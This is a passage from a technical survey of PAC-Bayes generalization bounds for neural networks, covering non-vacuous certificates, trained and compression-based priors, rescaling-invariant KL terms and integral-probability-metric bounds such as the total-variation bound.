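If the training error is zero, the last term vanishes and the gap shrinks in proportion to KL/n instead of its square root. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 1,000, a posterior with no training errors has a certificate of 9.6%, compared with 22.5% from McAllester's bound. At a training error of 2%, the certificates are 15% and 25%. The sharper theorem gives a certificate below 1 unless every training prediction is wrong, so a certificate is useful only if it is below the error rate of guessing, which is 50% for two balanced classes and 90% for ten.

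### Choosing the noise by minimising the bound

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and asked the network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Their procedure had five steps:

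1. Draw random starting weights w₀ and train an ordinary network from them on 55,000 images.
2. Centre a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights, with a separate width for each weight.
3. Centre a Gaussian prior on w₀, with one width for all weights. The starting weights are a valid centre because they do not depend on the data.
4. Run 200,000 more steps of gradient descent on the bound itself, with a smooth loss in place of the 0-1 loss. These steps adjust the posterior's centre, all its widths and the prior's width.
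5. Draw 150,000 networks from the final posterior to estimate its training error, then compute the certificate.

Step 4 tunes the prior's width after seeing the data, which the theorem does not directly allow. Dziugaite and Roy therefore fixed a grid of possible widths in advance and divided δ among them. At their starting width, this adds about 12 to the KL term, which is negligible here.

The best certificate was 16.1%, for a network with 471,000 parameters. The noisy network made 3.4% errors on the test set, and the original network 1.8%. Across six architectures the certificates ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while a bound from held-out data was about 3%. A control network trained on random labels, which nobody can predict on new images, had a KL divergence of 201,131, compared with 5,144 for the 16.1% network, and its bound was vacuous.

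This technique mainly reduces the width term of the KL divergence. Making the posterior's standard deviation ten times smaller than the prior's for every weight would add 1.81 per weight, but the optimisation narrows the posterior only for weights where the training error requires it. The total KL divergence of 5,144, including the shift term, averages 0.011 per weight. Centring the prior on w₀ also helps with the shift term, which then measures how far training moved the weights instead of how large they are.

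Progress with this kind of prior has been slow. In 2021 the best certificate on ten-class MNIST for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units was 31.6%. In 2025 García-Pérez and colleagues reached 31.5% with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, they reached 73.8% with a network of about 10,000 parameters. With larger networks the optimisation often left the posterior at the prior, which gives a KL divergence of zero and a useless predictor. They attribute this to a KL penalty that grows with the number of parameters. Their experiments support this only in part, since a network with 32 times as many parameters still had a certificate of 75.8%.

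Some of the KL term in these bounds is an artefact of how the weights represent the network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it changes the KL divergence but not the network's predictions. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the rescaling with the smallest KL divergence. They can choose the rescaling after seeing the data because the theorem also holds with an even smaller divergence that these rescalings don't change. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the KL term typically fell to about a quarter of its size and the bound to about half, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

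### Training the prior on part of the data

The prior in a PAC-Bayes bound has to be independent only of the examples used to compute the bound, so the learner can train the prior on some of the data and evaluate the bound on the rest. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) applied this to deep networks in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*. They trained an ordinary network on 50% or 70% of the training set and centred a Gaussian prior on its weights. They then started the posterior at the prior and trained it on all the examples by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. They computed the risk certificate from the examples that the prior had not used.

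This technique reduces the shift, which is now the distance between a network trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it. At a width of 0.01, cutting the shift from 1 to 0.1 reduces its contribution to the KL from 5,000 to 50. The width term shrinks too, because a prior already centred on a good network can be narrow from the start, and the posterior doesn't need to be narrower.

For a small convolutional network on MNIST, replacing a random prior with a trained one reduced the certificate from 21.7% to 1.55%, the test error from 5.1% to 1.04%, and the KL divergence per example from 0.104 to 0.0001. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70% of the data had a certificate of 16.7% and a test error of 14.75%. Recalculating the two trained-prior certificates from the reported training errors and KL terms, with the sample size in the theorem set to the number of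 examples the prior did not use, gives slightly larger values of about 1.6% and 17.1%. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight certificates on six datasets and also finds that the learned prior is crucial.

### Priors that favour compressible networks

A third technique makes the number of weights almost irrelevant. Choose a code in advance that describes networks as strings of bits, and give a network with a description of ℓ bits a prior probability of about 2^(−ℓ). This prior puts positive mass on individual networks, so a Dirac posterior has a finite KL divergence of

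KL ≤ ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ,

where the last term pays for stating the length of the description. The resulting bound covers an ordinary deterministic network, provided that it is the compressed one. Each kilobyte adds about 5,500 to the KL divergence.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied a standard compression pipeline to networks for ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their error bound was 96.5%, barely better than guessing. They estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size they achieved. This agrees with the theorem above, which gives a bound of about 32% at that size, against a test error of 30%.

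Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed much further by restricting the training itself. They wrote the weights of the network as

w = w₀ + Av,

where w₀ is a random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and v is a vector of k numbers, with k far smaller than the number of weights d. Training changes only v. They then rounded each entry of v to one of a few levels, which they learned along with v, and encoded the result so that common levels take fewer bits. For example, if k = 1,000 and each entry takes 2 bits on average, with seven levels, the whole description takes about 2,200 bits and the KL divergence is about 1,500. The description also includes the choice of k and the other settings they tried, which adds a few bits. Anyone who knows the code can regenerate w₀ and A, so these add nothing.

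The technique reduces the dimension, so the KL divergence depends on the k numbers and the precision they need, whereas all d weights can contribute to the width term in the Gaussian formula. On MNIST, the best compressed network took up 0.38 KB, compared with 6.23 KB for Zhou and colleagues, and the certificate fell from 46% to 11.6%. On ImageNet, the size fell from 358 KB to 46.3 KB, but the certificate was still above 93%.

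*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used the same approach to get the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Its parametrisation, SubLoRA, builds on LoRA, a common method that changes each large weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA generates those thin matrices from a short vector v, as above. With LoRA alone, the bound on top-1 error (how often the model's most likely next word-piece is wrong) was vacuous. These bounds treat a whole document as one example, which keeps n small and requires extreme compression. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts individual word-pieces instead, which makes n far larger and allows far larger models.

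### The certificates a replacement has to beat

The table lists the certificates for the zero-one loss, in percent. "Data-free" means the prior used no images from the dataset, and "trained" means it used some.

| Source | Prior | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | data-free, compression | 46 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | data-free, Gaussian | 21.7 | 90 | |
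| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | data-free, compression | 11.6 | 58.2 | 93.5 |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, 2025 | data-free, Gaussian | 31.5 | 73.8 | |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | trained, Gaussian | 1.55 | 16.7 | |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | trained, compression | 1.4 | 16.6 | 40.9 |
| Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | trained, Gaussian | 2.28 | 14.0 | |
| Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | trained, compression | 2.45 | 20.2 | |

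The 2026 figures come from *Bound to Disagree*, by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain. Their CIFAR-10 certificate of 14.0% is the lowest in the table, with a test error of 11.3% and a KL divergence of 1.62. The improvement over 2021 comes from a better network; the gap between certificate and test error is wider, at 2.7 points compared with 1.9 for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The 2026 MNIST figure is worse than the older ones, perhaps because Bazinet and colleagues set aside more of the images for other purposes and required 99% confidence.

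All these certificates apply to a noisy or compressed network, but practitioners usually deploy the original. Bazinet and colleagues transfer the guarantee to the original by bounding how often the two networks give different answers, which they estimate on held-out unlabeled images. The original's error is at most the substitute's certificate plus this bound on disagreement. For an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%, the resulting error bound is 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes substitute and 35.1% with a compressed one. A simpler substitute, trained on a random subset of the data and checked on the remainder, gave a tighter bound of 17.4%. That check is a test-set bound with no KL term.

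### The objection that the bound is a test set in disguise

The success of this simple check supports a broader criticism of trained priors. Haddouche and Guedj (2023), in *Wasserstein PAC-Bayes Learning*, argue that a bound with a trained prior mainly measures how good the network is after training, much as a test set does, and does not show whether the optimisation method reached a good solution, or why. They note that, in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the prior and the posterior perform about equally well. On MNIST both have 1.04% test error, and on CIFAR-10 the 15-layer posterior improves on its prior only from 14.90% to 14.75%. Nearly all the learning happened while training the prior, and the theorem places no limit on that stage.

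García-Pérez and colleagues make the same criticism and therefore leave trained priors out of their study. Lotfi and colleagues tested it by taking the network at the centre of a trained prior and applying Hoeffding's inequality to its errors on the remaining data, without the PAC-Bayes step. The resulting bound was competitive with earlier bounds based on trained priors, and sometimes better.

A calculation from the figures of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues supports this. Suppose a network chosen without the held-out images has the same error rate on them as the posterior, 1.27% on MNIST and 15.5% on CIFAR-10. A plain test-set bound with the same confidence then gives 1.4% and 16.3%, slightly better than the published certificates of 1.55% and 16.7%. The PAC-Bayes numerator contains ln(2√n/δ), about 9, plus the KL term, whereas the test-set bound contains only ln(1/δ), about 3.

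One reply is that the PAC-Bayes bound remains valid if the learner goes on to train on the held-out images, whereas a test-set bound does not. So far, this extra training has brought little improvement. The largest gain was for a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10 whose prior had used half the data. Further training with one of the objectives reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, but the larger KL term raised the certificate to 37.3%, compared with 29.0% for a posterior that stayed close to the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificates to choose among hundreds of training settings without a validation set. A test-set bound can also be used this way, since allowing for 600 candidates adds only ln 600, or 6.4, to its numerator.

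To explain generalisation, Lotfi and colleagues recommend data-free priors instead, because the KL term then accounts for everything the network learned from the dataset. Their bounds respond to the structure of the data. When they shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the bound was 100% at every k. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks, which exploit the arrangement of an image, lost their advantage over fully connected ones. The MNIST bounds were nearly the same for training with random batches (11.55%) and on the full dataset (11.20%), which suggests that the randomness of SGD is not necessary for generalisation.

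Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that these bounds explain much. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the KL divergence of the compressed network stayed almost constant as the number of training examples grew. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error, so the bound was tight mainly because the compressed network fitted the data poorly. The KL term stayed almost constant partly because they fixed k, which meant the length of the description could hardly change, whereas Lotfi and colleagues choose k separately for each problem. The objection about training error is harder to answer, since the original networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Lotfi and colleagues also concede that their bounds favour smaller models, although larger ones tend to generalise better.

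Haddouche and Guedj also object to data-free priors. The KL term is known only after training, because the theory doesn't predict how far training will move the posterior from the prior. They want a guarantee that can be derived before training from the convergence of the optimisation method, but they know of no method that provably brings the posterior closer to its target in KL divergence at a known rate. Convergence proofs usually measure progress by the distance between weights, which is one reason Haddouche and Guedj are interested in Wasserstein distances.

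## Which distances between predictors the KL divergence registers

The case for Wasserstein distances usually begins with the criticism that the KL divergence ignores geometry. Haddouche and Guedj write that it fails to capture the geometric properties of the loss function, and Beck and colleagues add that it can be very large even when the prior and posterior are close under distances that reflect the geometry of the hypotheses. This criticism is correct about the KL formula, but it needs qualifying for the Gaussian distributions that most people use with it.

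### Neighbouring and distant hypotheses cost the same

The KL divergence depends only on the probabilities that the posterior and prior assign to each hypothesis, not on the distances between hypotheses. For example, suppose a predictor has a single weight that can be any whole number from 0 to 100, with a uniform prior. A posterior with all its mass on 50 has a KL divergence of ln 101, or 4.62. Moving a tenth of that mass to 51 lowers the KL divergence to 4.29, because the posterior is slightly less concentrated. Moving the tenth to 100 instead also gives 4.29, although the first move shifts the posterior by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 and the second by 5.

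With continuous weights, the KL divergence can be infinite whether the prior and posterior are close together or far apart. Let the prior be uniform between 0 and 0.001 and the posterior uniform between 0.002 and 0.003. The Wasserstein distance is 0.002 and the KL divergence is infinite. If the posterior is near 1,000 instead, the Wasserstein distance is about 1,000 and the KL divergence is still infinite.

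Behind both examples is the fact that relabelling the hypotheses leaves the KL divergence unchanged. Let T be any map on H, and let Q_T and P_T be the distributions of T(h) when h comes from Q and from P. The data-processing inequality, a standard result that *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves for a whole family of divergences, is

KL(Q_T‖P_T) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

A map T can hide a difference between the two distributions by merging hypotheses, but it cannot create one. If T is invertible, the inequality also applies to its inverse, so the two sides must be equal. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) notes that this argument works for every divergence that obeys the inequality. For the KL divergence, equality holds exactly when T merges only hypotheses with the same density ratio dQ/dP, a result that *Law invariant risk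 measures and information divergences* (2015) attributes to Kullback and Leibler.

Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance can change when the predictors are rearranged. Suppose the prior is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the posterior is uniform on its left half. The KL divergence is ln 2 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.25. Cutting the interval into 1,000 equal strips and shuffling them so that strips from the left and right halves alternate leaves the prior unchanged but spreads the posterior over 500 strips across the whole interval. The KL divergence is still ln 2, but the Wasserstein distance falls to 0.0005.

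A Wasserstein bound multiplies the distance by a Lipschitz constant for the gap. After the shuffle, the gap jumps at nearly every boundary between strips, so it usually has no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound does not improve. A change of units leaves the bound the same, since measuring the weight in thousandths multiplies the distance by 1,000 and divides the constant by 1,000. The KL bound needs no such compensation, which is an advantage because the learner never has to decide which hypotheses count as close.

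Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't account for the positions of the predictors either. Amit and colleagues point out that KL is an f-divergence, and that total variation is the only f-divergence that is also an integral probability metric. All f-divergences are computed from the density ratio alone, so relabelling the predictors leaves them unchanged. This includes total variation, even though it is never infinite.

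### How distance gets in through the prior

The KL divergence does depend on distance when the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same covariance σ²I. It then equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. This dependence comes from the prior, whose density falls with distance from its mean, rather than from the definition of the KL divergence.

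How the KL divergence grows with distance therefore depends on the shape of the distributions. The table gives it for one weight when the posterior is a shifted copy of the prior. The Laplace distribution is a two-sided exponential, with tails heavier than a Gaussian's and lighter than a Cauchy's.

| Shape of both distributions | Shift of 1 | Shift of 10 | Shift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, length 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
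| Gaussian, width 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.37 | 9.0 | 99 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

The Wasserstein distance between a Gaussian, Laplace or Cauchy distribution and a shifted copy of it equals the size of the shift. The KL divergence grows quadratically with the shift for the Gaussian, roughly linearly for the Laplace and only logarithmically for the Cauchy. A learner who expects training to move a few weights a long way can therefore reduce the KL divergence by choosing a heavy-tailed prior, provided that the posterior's tails are no heavier than the prior's.

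For small shifts, the last three rows all behave like a squared distance. *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) describes the general version, the Fisher-Rao metric, which is the second-order approximation to the KL divergence between nearby members of a family of distributions. Under this metric, two distributions are far apart if they are easy to tell apart from samples. Two Gaussians whose means differ by 1 are almost indistinguishable at width 10 and entirely distinct at width 0.001, so the KL divergence between them is 0.005 in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

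Haddouche and Guedj also object that the KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. It does so even for Gaussians of equal width. At width 1, shifting the mean by 10 gives a divergence of 50, while ten shifts of 1 give 0.5 each, or 5 in total. So one cannot show that training ends near some target, show that the target is near the prior, and add the two divergences to bound how far training ends from the prior. Their optimisation argument depends on adding distances in this way.

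### Weights or functions

Both the Gaussian KL divergence and the Euclidean Wasserstein distance measure how far the weights have moved. But the error rate depends only on the function the weights compute, and weights that are far apart can compute the same function.

A network with one hidden ReLU unit, f(x) = v·relu(w·x), computes the same function with weights (w, v) = (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1). With a Gaussian prior of width 1 centred at zero, and a posterior of width 1 centred on each pair of weights in turn, the KL divergence is 1 for the first pair and about 50 for the second. The Wasserstein distances are 1.4 and 10. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, McAllester's bound limits the generalization gap to 0.026 for the first pair and 0.056 for the second.

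These two posteriors are not quite the same randomised predictor, because the large w magnifies the noise on v. The product wv varies with a standard deviation of about 10 around the second network and 1.7 around the first. To get exactly the same predictor, the learner has to rescale the noise as well, to width 10 for w and 0.1 for v. The KL divergence is then 99, and W2, the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances, is 13.5. Multiplying w by λ and dividing v by λ leaves every prediction unchanged, but the KL divergence grows without limit, in proportion to λ². Rouchouse and colleagues use this kind of example to motivate their paper.

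*Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) applies the same rescaling to the prior and the posterior, which leaves the KL divergence unchanged because the rescaling is invertible. In the example, the KL divergence returns to 1, whereas the Wasserstein distance remains about 10. But the learner has to fix the prior before seeing the data, without knowing how training will balance w against v, and so cannot choose this rescaling in advance.

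### Splitting the KL divergence

How much of the KL divergence has nothing to do with predictions? Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, give an exact answer. Let Q_F and P_F be the distributions over functions that Q and P produce, and let Q(·|f) and P(·|f) be the distributions over the weights that compute a given function f. Then

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_F‖P_F) + the average over f from Q_F of KL( Q(·|f) ‖ P(·|f) ).

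The proof factors the density ratio at each setting of the weights into the ratio for its function and the ratio among the settings that share that function, then takes logarithms and averages over the posterior. Suppose four settings have prior probability 1/4 each, and the first two compute the same function. A posterior on the first setting alone has a KL divergence of ln 4, of which ln 2 comes from choosing the function and ln 2 from choosing one of its two settings. A posterior that splits its mass evenly between the two settings makes identical predictions but has a KL divergence of only ln 2.

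Any posterior can be changed to spread the mass on each function among that function's settings as the prior does, without changing its distribution over functions. The second term then vanishes, and Honavar and colleagues show that no posterior with the same distribution over functions has a smaller KL divergence. Since the risks depend only on the functions, McAllester's theorem and its sharper versions hold with KL(Q_F‖P_F) in place of KL(Q‖P). Honavar and colleagues stress that this is the classical theorem applied to a different set of hypotheses, not a new inequality.

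The reduction can be large. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights does not change the function, so a layer of h units has h! equivalent orderings. If the prior treats all orderings alike and the posterior concentrates around one of them, the second term is about ln(h!). For 600 units this is 3,242, which by itself would make the bound on the gap 0.40 with 10,000 examples. A prior centred on the random starting weights avoids much of this term if training moves the weights only a little, because the starting weights already distinguish the units.

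Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, derive the same split for rescaling. In their simplest example the predictor is f(x) = (ac)x, and all pairs (λa, c/λ) count as one hypothesis, the product ac. They emphasise that merging equivalent weights never raises the KL divergence but does not determine which prior to put on the merged hypotheses. They propose a prior, derived from the geometry of the redundant weights, that puts more probability on small products. In a regression with 64 coefficients, only three of them non-zero, it cut the KL term from 586 to 347 and the certificate from 0.128 to 0.100. In a small attention model the certificate fell only from 0.3013 to 0.3000, and for narrow priors the proposal increased the KL term.

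These experiments compare two priors on hypotheses that are already merged, so they do not measure the benefit of merging. The regression figures use a neutral prior of width 20, although the true coefficients are around 1. By the Gaussian formula, narrowing the neutral prior to width 1 would give a KL term of about 395 and a certificate of about 0.107, which would achieve most of the improvement. At that width, the other prior would still lower the KL term by a further 151.

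Merging weights that compute exactly the same function removes the KL divergence that comes from choosing between those weights, but not the divergence that comes from choosing between nearly identical functions. In the threshold problem of Livni and Moran, every threshold is a different function, so this merging has no effect. The ghost-sample method of Grünwald and colleagues succeeds on this problem because it also merges thresholds that give the same labels to all 2n sampled points.

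### Lifting out the rescaling

Nobody can compute KL(Q_F‖P_F) for real networks. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore use a representation between the weights and the function, which still determines the function but does not change when one rescales a ReLU unit. They call a map ψ from the weights to such a representation a lift. The only requirement for a valid bound is that ψ(w) determine the function.

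Their lift has one coordinate for every path from an input to an output, equal to the product of the weights along the path, and one for the sign of each weight. In the one-unit network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both become the product 1 with two positive signs. The signs are necessary because (−1, −1) has the same product but computes −relu(−x), a different function. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, describe this representation as a compromise that is finite-dimensional, unlike the space of functions, and invariant to rescaling, unlike the weights. The output is linear in the path products as long as the same units are active.

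McAllester's proof carries over almost word for word. The gap depends on the weights only through ψ(w), so one can treat ψ(w) as the hypothesis. The lifted prior, like the original, is independent of the data, so the change of measure gives a bound with KL(Q_ψ‖P_ψ). This is never larger than KL(Q‖P), by the data-processing inequality. In the one-unit example, the same randomised predictor can be written in two ways, with KL divergences of 1 and 99. Both versions have the same lifted KL divergence, which is at most 1. The ordering of the hidden units still adds to the lifted KL divergence, since swapping two units also swaps their paths.

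The lifted divergence cannot be computed in practice for networks of any substantial size, because products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian, paths that share a weight are not independent, and there are far too many paths. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 600 units and 10 outputs has about 836,000 weights and 2.8 billion paths. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore use their search for the best rescaling, which has one positive factor per hidden unit and gives an upper bound on the lifted divergence.

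If the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero, the problem is convex in the logarithms of the factors and has a single minimum. The algorithm adjusts one unit at a time with an exact formula and provably converges to that minimum. For the one-unit network, it reduces the KL divergence from 99 back to 1. For the posterior of width 1 centred on (10, 0.1), it reduces the divergence only from 50 to 9.1, because that posterior's predictions really are noisier.

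The fourfold reduction in the KL term and the halved bounds come from experiments on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. Some of that gain is probably due more to the width of the prior than to symmetry.

On MNIST the prior had width 1 and the posterior 0.03. If we ignore the means, a hidden unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights contributes 2,388 to the KL divergence. Multiplying the incoming weights by 33 and dividing the outgoing ones by 33 reduces this to 65, because the noise on the 784 incoming weights then nearly matches the prior and almost all of the remaining divergence comes from the 10 outgoing weights. A prior of width 0.03 would have reduced the contribution to zero without rescaling. In a trained network the means are not zero,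 which limits how much either change helps. The CIFAR-10 runs are better evidence on this point, since they varied the prior's width from 0.01 to 1.

### Why the lift is harder for Wasserstein distances

Wasserstein distances have no data-processing inequality, so lifting can increase them. Rouchouse and colleagues give the example of the one-unit networks (3, 3) and (0, 0). The sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates is 6 before the lift and 11 after it, with 9 coming from the product of the weights and 1 from each sign. For (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the lift reduces this distance from 9.9 to 0.

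A Wasserstein bound is also harder to prove valid, because the gap must be a Lipschitz function of the lifted coordinates ψ(w), while the KL proof only requires it to be a function of ψ(w). Gonon and colleagues proved most of what is required by showing that when the weights change, the network's output changes by at most the total change in the path products, times the larger of 1 and the largest input coordinate. The known Lipschitz constants for the lifted representation are still large, but much smaller than the usual ones for weights, which can grow exponentially with depth.

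The theorem of Gonon and colleagues holds only if no weight changes sign. This condition is hard to drop because the networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same path product but output 1 and 0, respectively, at x = 1. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore state their lifted Wasserstein bound only informally, and only for a prior and a posterior that both keep every weight to the same fixed sign. No Gaussian does this, and a Gaussian prior centred at zero gives each pattern of signs a probability of 2^(−d). To use the bound, a learner would have to choose the sign of every weight before seeing the data and prevent training from changing any of them.

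## Integral probability metrics and the total-variation bound

Amit and colleagues replace the KL divergence in McAllester's theorem with an integral probability metric, or IPM. An IPM compares two distributions by comparing averages. Take a class F of functions on the hypotheses, find the function whose average under Q differs most from its average under P, and use that difference as the distance:

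γ_F(Q, P) = the largest value of |E_Q[f] − E_P[f]| over all f in F.

The formula contains no density ratio, so the distance can stay finite when Q puts mass where P puts none.

### The class of functions determines the distance

If F contains only constant functions, the distance between any two distributions is zero. If F contains all bounded functions, with no common limit on their size, the distance between any two different distributions is infinite. Useful classes limit how large the functions can be or how fast they can change.

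If F contains all functions with values between 0 and M, the difference between the averages under Q and P is largest when f equals M wherever Q puts more probability than P and 0 everywhere else. This difference is M times the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same event, so γ_F = M·TV(Q, P).

If F instead contains all functions with Lipschitz constant at most K, then γ_F = K·W1(Q, P), a result called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality. Such functions change little over short distances, so moving probability mass a short way has little effect on their averages.

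A third class comes from a kernel, a function k(h, h′) that scores the similarity of two hypotheses, such as exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). F then contains weighted sums of the kernel centred at different hypotheses, with a limit on the overall size of each sum. The resulting IPM is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which researchers often use because they can estimate it from samples without knowing any densities.

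The table compares the distances when P and Q are Dirac distributions on two hypotheses a distance r apart, using the kernel above.

| Distance r | KL | TV | W1 | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | infinite | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 100 | infinite | 1 | 100 | 1.41 |

The KL divergence belongs to a different family, the f-divergences, which are averages under P of a convex function φ of the density ratio. The function φ(x) = x ln x gives the KL divergence, and φ(x) = |x − 1|/2 gives TV, the only distance in both families. No class F produces the KL divergence, because every IPM is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, and the KL divergence has neither property.

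Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds TV in terms of the KL divergence. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses it to show that a small KL term implies a small TV. TV gives no such upper bound on the KL divergence. If Q agrees with P except that it moves 1% of the mass outside the region P covers, TV is 0.01 and the KL divergence is infinite.

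### One changed line in the proof

The proof of McAllester's bound applies the Donsker-Varadhan inequality to g(h) = 2(n−1)Δ(h)². If g belongs to F, the definition of an IPM gives a replacement for that line, with γ_F in place of the KL divergence:

E_Q[g] ≤ γ_F(Q, P) + E_P[g] ≤ γ_F(Q, P) + ln E_P[exp(g)].

The second step is Jensen's inequality. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

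Δ(Q) ≤ √( (γ_F(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ).

F may depend on the training set, because the new line holds for each training set separately.

This proof requires g to belong to F, a condition the KL proof does not need. The learner cannot check it directly because g contains the unknown risk. Choosing F = {g} satisfies the condition, but the distance is then the unknown quantity the learner wanted to bound. With the Gaussian kernel above, every function in F is smooth, so F excludes the gap of a 0-1 loss, which jumps as the weights change.

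Boundedness is the easiest property to verify. A gap never exceeds 1, so g lies between 0 and 2(n−1), and the distance is 2(n−1)·TV. But the factor 2(n−1) cancels the denominator, leaving a bound of about √TV however many examples there are. The bound shrinks only if Δ² is small, or changes slowly, across all of H. Amit and colleagues therefore call their result a template. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) extends it to bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, and also notes that the result is informative only after someone chooses F.

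The new proof also uses a stronger exponential moment than it needs. The KL proof multiplies Δ² by 2(n−1) so that the KL term is divided by as much as possible. An IPM grows in proportion to g, so a larger multiplier doesn't shrink the IPM term. Multiplying by n instead, and using only the positive part of the gap, lowers the bound on the average of the exponential from n to 2. This reduces the confidence term from ln(n/δ)/(2(n−1)) to ln(2/δ)/n, or from 0.00061 to 0.00037 in the running example.

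### The total-variation bound

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, every hypothesis has a gap between −u and u. Then g lies between 0 and 2(n−1)u², and the IPM for functions in that range is 2(n−1)u²·TV. Using the other δ/2 for the template gives the bound of Amit and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

Δ(Q) ≤ √( u²·TV(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n−1)) ).

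With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and u = 0.10, the bound is 0.025 when the posterior equals the prior, as in McAllester's theorem. It rises to 0.056 at TV = 0.25 and 0.103 at TV = 1, slightly worse than u. Amit and colleagues describe the bound as interpolating between PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence.

A more elementary bound needs no exponential moments. The gap varies by at most 2u across H, so its average under Q exceeds its average under P by at most 2u·TV:

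Δ(Q) ≤ Δ(P) + 2u·TV(Q, P).

Because the prior is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits Δ(P) to 0.014 here, as it does for a single hypothesis. The resulting bound is smaller than that of Amit and colleagues when TV is below about 0.18 and larger above it. When u is large enough that the confidence terms are negligible, the two bounds reduce to 2u·TV and u√TV, which are equal at TV = 1/4.

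McAllester's KL theorem gives a bound that is never worse than theirs. Let t = TV(Q, P), and write Q = (1−t)C + tE, where C is the part that Q shares with P, rescaled to a probability distribution, and E is the rest. The density of C relative to P is at most 1/(1−t), so KL(C‖P) is at most ln(1/(1−t)), which is only 0.29 at t = 0.25. Applying McAllester's bound to C and the uniform bound to E gives

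Δ(Q) ≤ t·u + (1−t)·√( (ln(1/(1−t)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ).

This is never larger because the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, and (1−t)·ln(1/(1−t)) is at most t. The table compares the three bounds for the same n, δ and u.

| TV(Q, P) | Elementary bound | Bound of Amit and colleagues | Split bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
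| 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.103 | 0.100 |

Under the TV bound, the part of the posterior that overlaps the prior gets a PAC-Bayes guarantee with almost no added penalty, and the rest gets only the uniform guarantee.

Amit and colleagues also give a template based on the sharper theorem of Langford, Seeger and Maurer, and work it out for finite classes. If H contains 2^1000 hypotheses, TV is 0.5 and the posterior makes no training errors, the sharper version bounds the error rate by 3.5%, compared with 13.4% for the square-root version.

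### Classes with a finite VC dimension

For classifiers with the 0-1 loss, u comes from the VC dimension D. Classical theory gives a uniform bound of order √(D/n), and the TV bound becomes

Δ(Q) ≤ √( c·(D + ln(1/δ))/n · TV(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n−1)) ),

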